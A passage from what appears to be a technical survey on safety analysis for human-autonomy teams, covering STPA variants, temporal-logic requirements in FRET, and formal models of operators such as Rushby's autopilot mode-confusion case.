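A simplified version shows how this reduces the analyst's work. Each of the five actions has four possibilities: neither controller provides it, only the pilot does, only the autopilot does, or both do. That gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cases, as before. If the analyst first asks only whether *anyone* provides each action, there are $2^5 = 32$ broad cases. A broad case in which exactly three actions are provided covers $3^3 = 27$ detailed ones, because each of the three could come from the pilot, the autopilot or both. If that broad case is harmless whoever acts, the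 analyst can discard all 27 at once.

Before discarding a broad case, the analyst must show that none of the detailed cases inside it is hazardous, whoever acts. For example, "somebody steers the drone to a landing site" sounds safe, but it includes the case where both controllers steer the drone to different sites. Discarding the broad case without checking the detailed ones can miss the conflicts that the method is meant to find.

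For each unsafe combination that remains, the analyst looks for possible causes, first in each controller's own decisions and then in the nine dynamics. For example, a gap in control during a handover might come from a dropped link (dynamic connectivity) or from each controller believing the other is flying (cognitive alignment).

### What STPA-Teaming has found

Kopeikin and colleagues used the dimensions and dynamics to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including drone light shows, collision avoidance between aircraft, and crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones. All nine dynamics appeared, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already in use. Most of the examples came from papers on teaming, so the sample is not representative and probably exaggerates how common these dynamics are. Still, the results suggest that designers are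 planning teams that a one-controller analysis would fit poorly.

Kopeikin also tried the full method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the team had missed. Neogi and colleagues attribute this to the more detailed treatment of the nine dynamics, which exposed unsafe combinations that a coarser analysis would have abstracted away. The result is encouraging, but analysts who examine a system a second time and ask more questions will almost always find something new. An equally long second analysis with ordinary STPA would have to find less to show that the gain came from the method.

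*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop's 2024 master's-level thesis at MIT, also applies the method, in this case to aircraft that must keep narrow laser beams pointed at each other in flight. Bishop identified ways the aircraft could lose communication through poor coordination as well as through broken components. The system was still an early concept, so nobody could compare these scenarios with real operation.

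### Starting from the messages that pass between them

Larwood and colleagues illustrate a lighter method with their air traffic control example. The method represents the operator and machine as two linked loops, each of which observes, orients (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. Wherever information passes from one loop to the other, the analyst works through a list of questions about possible failures.

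The first questions about an AI's output are how often it is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. The remaining questions about the AI are how it handles uncertainty and whether it copes near the edge of its operational design domain. A separate set of questions is about whether the operator will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

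An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land it sooner. By asking the questions about the landing-sequence software, the analyst finds that its advice might keep changing and might be slow to understand. The analyst then traces each failure forwards to its effects, such as a controller ignoring the advice, and backwards to its causes. Possible causes include unusual traffic at the edge of what the software was designed to handle, which could make its advice worse, and small changes in the data, which could make the sequence change repeatedly.

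The method needs little more than an activity diagram and people who know the system, and its questions cover faults typical of AI that STPA's four categories do not mention. For example, a "recommend sequence" command that changes every few seconds might never look wrong in any single instance. Larwood and colleagues say their questions are not exhaustive and do not replace human-factors or system-safety work.

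A more serious weakness is that the analysis starts from messages already on the diagram. The Uber car in Tempe did not alert its operator when it began its one-second delay, so a diagram of that design would have had no arrow for such an alert, and the analysis would have had nothing to examine. STPA is better at finding missing messages because it starts with what each controller needs to know.

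### When a proof leaves out the dangerous case

As in the storeroom example, a proof that a design is safe does not cover a danger missing from the model. *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis* (Sun and Fleming, 2022) presents STPA+, a method for building a better model before the proof begins. Fleming's group at Iowa State University developed it for NASA. Sun and Fleming criticise STPA because analysts rely on the "art of modeling" to turn an existing design into a control structure, and the two may not match. STPA+ instead derives the design from the hazards.

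It first adds timing to the safety constraints. A rule that a car must keep its distance from other traffic does not say *when* it should merge onto a motorway. Sun and Fleming divide the time available, $\mathcal{T}$, into a period when the car must start merging because its lane is about to end, periods when it must not start because there is no gap, and the time left over, when it can start or wait:

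$$\text{can start} = \mathcal{T} \cap \neg(\text{must start} \cup \text{must not start})$$

Suppose the car has eight seconds and must start between seconds 6 and 8 if it has not already started. A gap in the traffic makes it safe to start between seconds 3 and 7, so the car can start or wait between seconds 3 and 6, and must start between 6 and 7 if it has waited. If the gap instead closes at second 5, the whole "must start" period falls inside a "must not start" period. A car that has waited until then has no safe option, so its controller needs a rule for noticing the closing gap earlier.

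Next, STPA+ attaches assumptions to the limits in the model. In one of Sun and Fleming's examples, an electric aircraft descends to a landing pad at a constant angle. The permitted angles depend on the battery, the crosswind, the payload, the local elevation and the landing site's normal operation. In an emergency the site may open a backup pad that requires a different angle, and a proof based on the normal angles would not cover that landing.

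The last part of STPA+ is a template for the controller, whether that is a person, a machine or both. Analysts use it to examine how each decision could go wrong even if no component fails. There may be no safe choice, a safe choice may become unsafe, the decision may come too late, or the situation may change while the command takes effect. Checking for this last problem would have prompted an analyst to consider the drone's late video. The template has 33 main sub-decisions and 12 supporting ones.

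This precision requires someone to supply the equations and timings, which is feasible for a car approaching the end of a lane but much harder for an operator deciding whether to trust an alert. STPA+ also leaves component failures, such as a broken sensor, to conventional model-based analysis. Sun and Fleming illustrate STPA+ with small examples and do not test whether engineers who use it miss fewer scenarios.

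### Drone operators in Norway

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied a different extension of STPA, called STPA-Coordination, to people flying real drones. It checks nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied the establishment's five-day course for operators of the Valkyrie swarm. The course had a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees managed up to three drones and took turns as mission operator, who assigns tasks, and vehicle operator, who handles jobs such as launch, landing and batteries.

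The researchers analysed two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the other went ahead under low cloud and poor visibility. Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a peer, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so frequently that trainees missed other cues. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or a battery ran low, but trainees were unsure whether the drones would continue a task and which sensors they would prioritise.

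Testing the fallback software alone would not have revealed that uncertainty. Stensrud and colleagues propose an interface that shows the status of each task and who has authority, along with more practice in changing scenarios. They conclude that their measures improved coordination, but they report no before-and-after data. The course's observers had also noticed coordination problems before the analysis began. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the method helps to organise known problems and turn them into requirements than that it can predict new problems. Simulators may also miss some problems, because they reproduce real time pressure and stress poorly.

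### Completeness and the analyst

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because a controller either provides an action or does not, and if it does, the problem must lie in the action itself, its timing or its duration. But the categories cover only the actions, contexts and hazards that analysts have thought of. Someone who never considers video delay can fill in every cell of the drone's table without discovering how the pilot might order a landing above a road.

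Drawing a command as feedback matters less than some other mistakes. The third step will skip the command, but the fourth should still reveal what happens when it is late or missing. The control structure is less help with purely physical effects, such as a battery fire spreading to the radio, because it shows who controls what, not which parts are close together.

STPA's developers have tried to make the method depend less on individual skill. An early report by Thomas described the application of STPA as "ad-hoc", with no rigorous procedures, and proposed a formal structure for it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduced a more structured way to write loss scenarios, partly because newcomers may get stuck. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* recommends starting with a few broad scenarios that cover each class of cause, and adding detail only where the designers have not found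 a solution. A reviewer can then see which classes have no scenarios, which is difficult with a long list of separate ones.

Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim about STPA's performance. They write that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees (which trace an accident back through combinations of failures), STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good kind of test because the right answer is known independently of the method. But Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, and a count of extra scenarios does not show how many hazards no method found.

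A project can roughly estimate how many hazardous scenarios it has missed by having two teams analyse the same design separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, which makes 50 different scenarios. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to find, its 30 would be about half of the total. That puts the total at about 60, with ten still missing. The true total is probably higher, because teams trained in the same method are likely to overlook the same things.

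## Writing requirements that can be checked

A hazard analysis produces safety constraints in ordinary English, such as "the drone must keep a minimum distance from people". Nobody can test a flight against that constraint until someone has decided what the distance is, how to measure it and whether a brief lapse counts as a violation. A wrong decision can go undetected through every later proof, because verification checks the system only against what the engineers wrote down.

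### What to ask for

Many of a team's requirements come from hazards, but analysts overlook things, so a checklist of what other teams have needed is useful. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compiled one in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, using 361 requirements from 14 standards, regulations, reports and papers. They sorted these into six categories and 21 subcategories, then tried the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources.

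| Category | Typical requirement | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Show the operator the robot's current state | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Make clear who should do each task | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Explain a recommendation | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Enter a safe mode after a failure | 61 | 60 |
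| Team performance monitoring | Watch for signs that the operator is tired | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | Give the robot sensors accurate enough for the work | 76 | 104 |

The subcategories covered 412 of the 448 new requirements. The other 36 each fitted one of the six categories but none of its subcategories. Of these, 21 were about the robot's social manner and keeping people engaged, nine were about explanation and acceptance, and six were about assessing the robot's performance. The six about performance matter most for safety, because they show that the scheme had no subcategory for monitoring the robot, although it had one for the robot monitoring the human.

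Requirements also differ by domain. Manufacturing supplied 39 of the 40 requirements about the physical workspace. Communication and decision support accounted for 42% of the requirements in healthcare but only 5% in emergency response. Of the 448 requirements across all six domains, only eight dealt with recovering from failure, restarting, overriding the robot or reporting that a decision aid cannot help. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that engineers under-specify what happens at failure, restart and handover. That is plausible, since accidents such as the Tempe crash happen at these moments, but the counts are weak evidence. The aviation requirements came from just two sources, and one well-written shutdown requirement may be enough for a whole system. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a draft than as a measure of what engineers in a field have neglected.

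General requirements still need to be adapted to each job. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore need at least nine interviews.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a trace as a series of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as speed, and attaches a time window to its operators. The first four rows of the table use LTL and the last three use STL, with times in seconds.

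| Operator | Teamwork requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}$, always | The robot never moves while the operator holds the stop button | $\mathbf{G}(\text{held} \rightarrow \neg\text{moving})$ |
| $\mathbf{F}$, eventually | The remote assistant eventually answers every call from a car | $\mathbf{G}(\text{call} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{answer})$ |
| $\mathbf{X}$, at the next step | One step after the operator presses stop, the robot is stationary | $\mathbf{G}(\text{press} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\text{stationary})$ |
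| $\mathbf{U}$, until | The autopilot keeps control until the pilot confirms the handover | $\text{autopilot}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{confirm}$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}$, throughout a window | For ten seconds after a person comes near, the arm moves at 0.25 m/s or less | $\mathbf{G}(\text{near} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(v \leq 0.25))$ |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}$, at some time in a window | Within five seconds of an alert, the car slows to below 10 m/s | $\mathbf{G}(\text{alert} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}(v < 10))$ |
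| $\mathbf{U}_{[0,8]}$, until, within a window | After asking the pilot to take over, the drone stays above 20 metres until the pilot does so, within eight seconds | $\mathbf{G}(\text{ask} \rightarrow (h > 20)\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,8]}\ \text{pilot})$ |

"Until" requires the second event to happen, so the last formula fails if the pilot does not respond in time, even if the drone behaves correctly.

For missions that end, engineers can use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the run is over. They can then conclude from a complete record that a run violated an "eventually" requirement, which they could not conclude from a partial record.

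### One sentence, two formulas

The drone in the earlier example ran low on charge because its pilot forgot that taking manual control turned off the automatic landing. Suppose the designers respond with the general rule "warn the operator before changing mode". NASA's standard for human-system interaction similarly requires notifying the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations, but leaves open whether the notice comes before or after the change.

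Let $w$ mean that the drone gives a warning and $c$ that it changes mode. On one reading, no change may happen until there has been a warning:

$$\varphi_1 = \big(\neg c\ \mathbf{U}\ (w \wedge \neg c)\big) \vee \mathbf{G}\,\neg c$$

The second part covers runs in which the mode never changes. On another reading, a warning must come one step before *every* change:

$$\varphi_2 = \mathbf{G}(\mathbf{X}\,c \rightarrow w)$$

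The two formulas disagree about this trace:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Mode change | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The first formula accepts the trace because a warning came before the first change, and the formula requires nothing after that warning. The second rejects it because the change at step 4 had no warning at step 3. Most operators would presumably want the second reading, but it is still inadequate. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the warning comes too late to be useful. In addition, a drone that sounded its warning continuously would satisfy both formulas.

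### Structured English and the dressing robot

Few engineers write formulas like these by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in restricted English, which it translates into logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes FRET's current sentence structure. A sentence has up to seven fields, in a fixed order: the mode in which the requirement applies, the triggering condition, the component, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the required response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

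FRET's words have exact meanings that an English reader may not expect. "Upon" a condition triggers the response only when the condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every step at which the condition is true. A robot that must slow down immediately *upon* a person coming near is therefore allowed to speed up again while the person is still there. "Before" means $\varphi_1$, so one early warning can satisfy the requirement permanently unless a triggering condition restarts it. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually".

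Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used the tool on a robot that helps people to get dressed. They started with 146 English requirements that an earlier team, which included three of the four researchers, had derived from an analysis of the robot's hazards. One of these hazards was "User obstructs path". The corresponding requirement was to track the user's position, alert them at a boundary and/or provide an emergency stop. It bundled several duties together, and "and/or" left it unclear which ones were compulsory. Chakraborty and colleagues split it into three:

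- When the robot detects a potential collision, it immediately pauses and reminds the user to keep still.
- When the user moves outside the robot's operating range, the robot alerts them.
- When the robot detects a risk of collision with the user, it makes an emergency stop.

The first was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing, so one formula could serve both. Splitting and merging turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct ones. The researchers recorded which hazards each formula came from, so that an engineer who later wants to delete a formula can see why it is there.

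All 146 requirements went into FRET in some form, but some contained vague terms that a robotics expert had to quantify. Drawing on experience of laboratory experiments, the expert took "timely" to mean 30 seconds in one place and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions to mean a probability of at least 0.9. The pause above applies only to collisions that the robot detects, so a robot could miss one potential collision in ten, not pause for it, and still meet both requirements. Whether 0.9 is acceptable depends on how badly a collision could hurt someone, which FRET cannot determine.

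Other requirements described variables as "valid", "accurate", "correct" or "safe". The expert explained that these words overlap, since a correct value must also be valid and accurate, but FRET has no way to record such relationships. Another requirement was for the robot to listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and a separate one was for it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Although their purposes differed, both ended up with the same formula, which covered only stopping the feedback.

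The published formulas also show that a gap can easily remain after review. One English requirement is that the robot must stop moving when it loses track of the user. The FRET version begins with "upon", so its formula requires the robot to be still only at the step when tracking is lost. Unless another requirement prevents it, the robot could start moving again one step later, while it still can't locate the user. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would close the gap. A domain expert and a FRET expert had checked every requirement, and the project team had spent about ten hours discussing unclear wording with the domain expert.

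### Requirements with probabilities

Engineers who limit the probability of a failure, instead of forbidding it outright, have to be careful about which part of the sentence the probability applies to. Suppose something intrudes on the runway in one take-off in 1,000. Let $i$ mean that there is an intrusion and $d$ that the software detects it. Compare:

$$P_{\geq 0.99}[\mathbf{G}(i \rightarrow d)] \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}(i \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.99}[d])$$

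A switched-off detector meets the first requirement, because 999 out of 1,000 take-offs have no intrusion to detect, but it fails the second, which applies the probability only to take-offs with an intrusion. This is why Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues put FRET's probability field after the condition.

The developers tried the extended tool on 391 requirements from published work and an aviation company, and could express 334 of them, including all 21 from the company. Many of the rest involved time limits that FRET does not support, such as a window that starts later than zero. Their checks also caught a subtle mistake in an early version of the translation, which imposed no requirement if the system entered a mode and never left it. The developers, who are specialists in logic, write that their automated tests were essential for finding such errors.

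The probability in a requirement also determines how much testing it needs. If a detector makes no mistakes in 299 independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time. To be equally confident that it works at least 99.99% of the time, they need almost 30,000 trials without a mistake. The trials also have to resemble real operation, which is harder to arrange than a large number of trials.

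### When nobody can define the right answer

One of the company's requirements is that, during automatic take-off, the software must detect a runway intrusion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. The logic is precise, but "intrusion" refers to what is actually on the runway, and the software has only sensor data about that. Engineers can check the requirement in a simulator or on recordings that people have labelled, but the aircraft cannot check it in flight using the same cameras it uses to detect intrusions. The labels also depend on somebody's decision about whether, say, a bird or a plastic bag counts as an intrusion.

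Engineers can check some useful properties of perception software without knowing the right answer. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object. Testing against a requirement to keep that history would have exposed the problem on any recording in which an object's class changed, whether or not either class was right. Engineers can also require that software which detects a person in an image still detects them when the brightness changes slightly. Software could meet both requirements and still fail to recognise pedestrians, so tests on labelled data are still necessary.

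### The operational design domain

Most requirements hold only within the operational design domain. If $D$ means that the drone is inside its domain, the requirement $\varphi$ becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(D \rightarrow \varphi)$$

The formula applies only inside the domain $D$, so a vague or narrow $D$ can make a weak system look good. One of the aviation requirements is that the software's estimate must equal the true value under "ideal conditions", which is hard to check until someone defines those conditions. A drone's domain might specify wind below 10 m/s, daylight and a video delay of less than half a second. For a human-autonomy team, the domain should also cover the operator, for example by limiting each pilot to three drones and a two-hour shift.

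The designers then need requirements for the edge of the domain. The drone must detect that it is leaving the domain, tell the pilot and reach a safe state, all in conditions that its other requirements don't cover. The designers must also decide what happens to duties already under way. Suppose an alert requires the drone to act within five seconds, but after two seconds the wind rises and takes the drone outside its domain. Whether it must still act in time depends on where the engineer placed $D$ in the formula.

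### Social, legal and ethical rules

Under Rule 163 of the UK's Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, but should not cut in. Human drivers learn from experience what this means. An engineer has to specify numbers, such as the smallest acceptable gap at each speed, and these will probably be wrong in some traffic.

Ethical and social rules also tend to have exceptions. A dressing robot should stop when the user asks it to, unless stopping would leave their arm trapped in a sleeve. Exceptions are easy to mistranslate, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found when they gave 15 English requirements to six language models. The models, all older than today's strongest, were right on the first attempt between 63% and 83% of the time. They did worst, at 17%, on a rule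 that allowed manual override except in two special conditions. A typical wrong answer had the form

$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p\big)$$

where $a$ means that automatic control is on, $e$ and $h$ are the special conditions, and $p$ means that the system permits override. The formula makes override available in ordinary conditions. When $e$ or $h$ holds, it requires nothing, so a system that permits a forbidden override still passes. The engineer needs a second formula for the exceptions: $\mathbf{G}((e \vee h) \rightarrow \neg p)$.

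Values sometimes conflict. A dressing robot needs to see its user to avoid hitting them, but the user may not want a camera on while they undress. Logic can show that "always track the user" and "never film the user undressed" are incompatible for a robot that relies on a camera, but people have to decide which should take priority. Ethical requirements seem to be rare in practice. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues found no case studies that included them when compiling their taxonomy.

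### Consistency, realisability and vacuity

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. That is a low bar, because the trace may depend on luck. A set is realisable if some system could satisfy it *whatever* the surroundings do:

$$\text{consistent: } \exists\,\text{trace} \models \varphi \qquad\qquad \text{realisable: } \exists\,\text{system}\ \forall\,\text{surroundings: trace} \models \varphi$$

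Suppose the drone must warn the pilot at least five seconds before any mode change and must be in safe mode within one second of a sensor failure. The two rules are consistent, because a flight in which no sensor fails can satisfy both. But if the drone starts in normal mode and a sensor fails in the first second, the drone would have needed to give its warning before the flight began, so no design can meet both rules. The engineers might exempt emergency changes and require the drone to notify the pilot as it makes them.

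Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar conflict in the dressing requirements. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Another required it to use several means of communication before confirming a command if the speech was incomplete. A command that is both ambiguous and incomplete triggers both rules, but confirming it immediately leaves no time to use several means of communication first. The researchers proposed a new version of the first rule but did not report whether it resolved the conflict. The checker also found many requirements that failed at the first step because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. It timed out on several groups of requirements and did not account for any of the probabilities. The researchers also checked each category of the taxonomy separately, so they could have missed a conflict between, say,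 a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

When engineers check the machine's requirements, they treat the operator as part of its surroundings. The storeroom robot cannot guarantee a delivery if people never leave the room, so the engineers might write "*if* everyone eventually leaves, the robot eventually delivers". This requirement is realisable, but a robot could also satisfy it without delivering anything, by parking in the doorway so that nobody can leave. Requirements should not rely on assumptions about people that the machine can make false.

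The doorway robot satisfies its requirement vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason. A more common case is a rule such as "whenever the operator presses override, the robot stops", which holds in any model where nobody can press override. To detect this, an engineer can replace the response with something impossible:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{override} \rightarrow \text{false})$$

If the model still passes, override never happens in it, and the original result was worthless.

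A formula can pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL and checks its own output. In tests, 86.2% of its formulas had valid syntax, could be satisfied and were not trivial, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the English. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that engineers get false assurance when a plan passes verification against a wrong formula, and it lists proving the translation correct as an open problem.

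### Review by the people concerned

People are often poor judges of whether a formula means what they want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team playing capture-the-flag on a grid and asked whether every plan that met each specification would win the game. They were right 45% of the time, while guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%. They were better at recognising good specifications than at rejecting bad ones, and in a safety review, accepting a bad specification is the more dangerous error. Presenting the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

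*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand LTL, points out that nothing catches the mistake when someone misreads their own formula, because the tool applies the formula as written.

People may find it easier to judge examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds a run satisfying one candidate formula but not another, then asks the user whether that run is acceptable. In one example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. One formula requires a delivery at some point after each pickup, and the other requires it before the next pickup. The program presents a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, and the user's answer eliminates one of the formulas. In tests on 36 specifications, the program started with ten labelled runs and found the right formula after fewer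 than seven questions on average.

The "user" in these tests was a program that already knew the right formula and never made a mistake. A real operator might answer that it depends on whether the robot can carry two objects at once. The program asking the questions cannot use that answer, but the engineer would learn from it that the specification is missing a variable.

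## Modelling the operator

A program that checks whether a drone and its pilot meet a requirement needs a model of both. Engineers can derive the drone's model from its design, but they have no equivalent source for the pilot's. The safest choice is to let the modelled pilot do anything at any time, because the proof would then hold for every real pilot. Such a proof usually fails, because the modelled pilot could order a landing while the drone is above a road. Engineers therefore restrict what the modelled pilot can do. Each restriction is an assumption about how real pilots behave, and published proofs often leave these assumptions unstated.

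*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) covers dozens of ways to model the operator. Most of those relevant to proofs fall into four groups.

| Model | What it represents | What it can reveal | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | The steps the operator should take, sometimes with slips added | A normal step or a slip that leads to a hazard | Procedures, interviews, observation |
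| Cognitive model | How the operator chooses goals and actions | Errors that a design invites, and why | Findings from psychology, expert knowledge of the job |
| Mental or belief model | What the operator thinks is going on | Surprises and false confidence | Training material, questionnaires |
| Markov model | The chance of each action, given workload or fatigue | How often the team fails, or how long it takes | Records of many decisions |

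### Task models and slips

A task model breaks a job into activities and each activity into single actions, with conditions for when each can start. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a task model for a driver with a simple cruise control. The driver's activities are holding a chosen speed, avoiding merging traffic and responding to a traffic light. A program searched for a run in which the car doesn't stop at a red light, and found one. In that run, the driver sets the cruise control, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and later takes their foot off the accelerator because the light is red. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it and drives through the light.

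The driver in this run does only what the task model allows. Task models are good for finding cases like this, where a reasonable procedure and a reasonable machine together produce a bad outcome. A real driver would probably notice that the car was not stopping and brake, so the result points to a hazard in the design but gives little evidence of how often it would affect real drivers.

Analysts can also have a program add slips to the model. One method lets the operator get any action wrong, for instance by skipping or repeating it. Another alters the conditions for starting an activity, to imitate lapses of attention. Bolton and colleagues report that these methods exposed problems with a radiation therapy machine and a pump that patients use to give themselves pain relief. The analyst has to cap the number of slips, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A procedure with 20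 steps and four possible slips at each can go wrong in 80 ways with one slip, 3,040 ways with two and 72,960 ways with three.

A slip is a small departure from a procedure that the operator is otherwise following. A model that allows two or three slips would not describe the operator in Tempe, who was watching television, or pilots who save an aircraft by doing something that isn't on any checklist.

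### Cognitive models

A cognitive model contains rules for how people choose goals and actions. Errors can arise from these rules, so the model can help explain why an operator would make a slip, which a task model with slips cannot do. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a cash machine. The customer's main goal is to get cash, with secondary goals of getting a receipt and getting the card back. Under one rule, people may stop once they have achieved their main goal. The analysis showed that a customer could take the cash and leave the card behind. The researchers then changed the machine to return the card before giving out the cash, and proved that this error could no longer happen.

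Psychologists call this a post-completion error. The drone pilot could make one too, by taking manual control to look at something and forgetting to hand control back after seeing it, which would leave the automatic landing switched off. A remedy like the cash machine's would be to make the drone's close-up view available only while the pilot holds down the manual control, so that letting go returns control automatically.

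A cognitive model produces only the errors whose causes are in its rules, so if it produces none, its rules may have left out a cause such as boredom or haste. Wang and Pinto judge general-purpose cognitive models to be brittle, hard to build and unsuitable for systematic verification. Researchers mostly run these models as simulations, which test one scenario at a time and cannot prove that an error never happens. Bolton and colleagues found no study that compared cognitive models with task models on the same system. A cognitive model is probably worth the extra effort when a known error keeps recurring and the designers need to know its cause.

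### The autopilot that did not level off

Mode confusion occurs when the operator thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another, so the next command has an unexpected effect. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a program can search for such surprises in advance. Its example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

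One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should make the aircraft level off at the chosen height, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back in an ordinary climbing mode, with nothing armed to end the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The captain remarked that the capture hadn't armed and intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the capture was no longer armed had been a small display window going blank.

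Rushby's model of the machine has two variables, the autopilot's mode and whether the capture is armed. It leaves out height and speed because the surprise depends only on changes of mode. The pilot's mental model has a single variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. This becomes true when the pilot arms the capture, and false when the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot disarms the capture. A pilot with this mental model need not know that the levelling-off mode exists.

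Let $e$ mean that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, $a$ that the capture is armed and $l$ that the autopilot is in its levelling-off mode. The aircraft is set to level off if either $a$ or $l$ is true, so the pilot is right at every step if

$$\mathbf{G}\big(e \leftrightarrow (a \vee l)\big)$$

The program tried the possible events in every order and found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

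| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climbing | No | Yes |

The requirement still holds in the third row because the autopilot is levelling off. It fails in the fourth row, which is what happened in the simulator.

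Repairing the design was harder. Leveson and a colleague had already found the problem by examining a specification by hand, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found that a pilot who told the autopilot to hold its current altitude during the climb would now disarm the capture without realising it. Rushby undid that part of the change, and the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, they would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Disabling the button in that mode removed the last mismatch.

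Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation could flip at any moment. If a cockpit light showed whether the capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, no action led to a surprise. This result supports having the light, but it depends on the pilot looking every time.

Rushby did not know whether his model of the autopilot matched the real one, and he based the pilot's mental model on what a pilot might plausibly believe. This is good enough for finding traps, because a design that contradicts a natural expectation will probably surprise somebody. Finding no problems is weaker evidence, since the check covers only pilots who hold that belief. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's view that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run". They also describe a method that starts with everything the operator should know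 and lets the rarely used parts fade. With an autopilot, the faded knowledge led to mode confusion in rare conditions, which pilots practise least.

The comparison takes little effort to repeat once the models exist. Rushby suggests checking the mental model that pilots learned on one type of aircraft against the autopilot of another, to find what their retraining should emphasise. A fleet manager could do the same before each software update.

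### Knowing and not knowing

Some models describe what operators know about their own knowledge. Let $K s$ mean that the pilot knows the state of the aircraft. Wang and Pinto describe a logic for a pilot who does not know the state and does not know that they don't know it:

$$\neg K s \wedge \neg K \neg K s$$

A pilot who realises they are lost will look for more information, but one who doesn't realise it has no reason to. The developers of this logic illustrated it with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Another group's model of the same flight reproduced the investigators' conclusion that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays.

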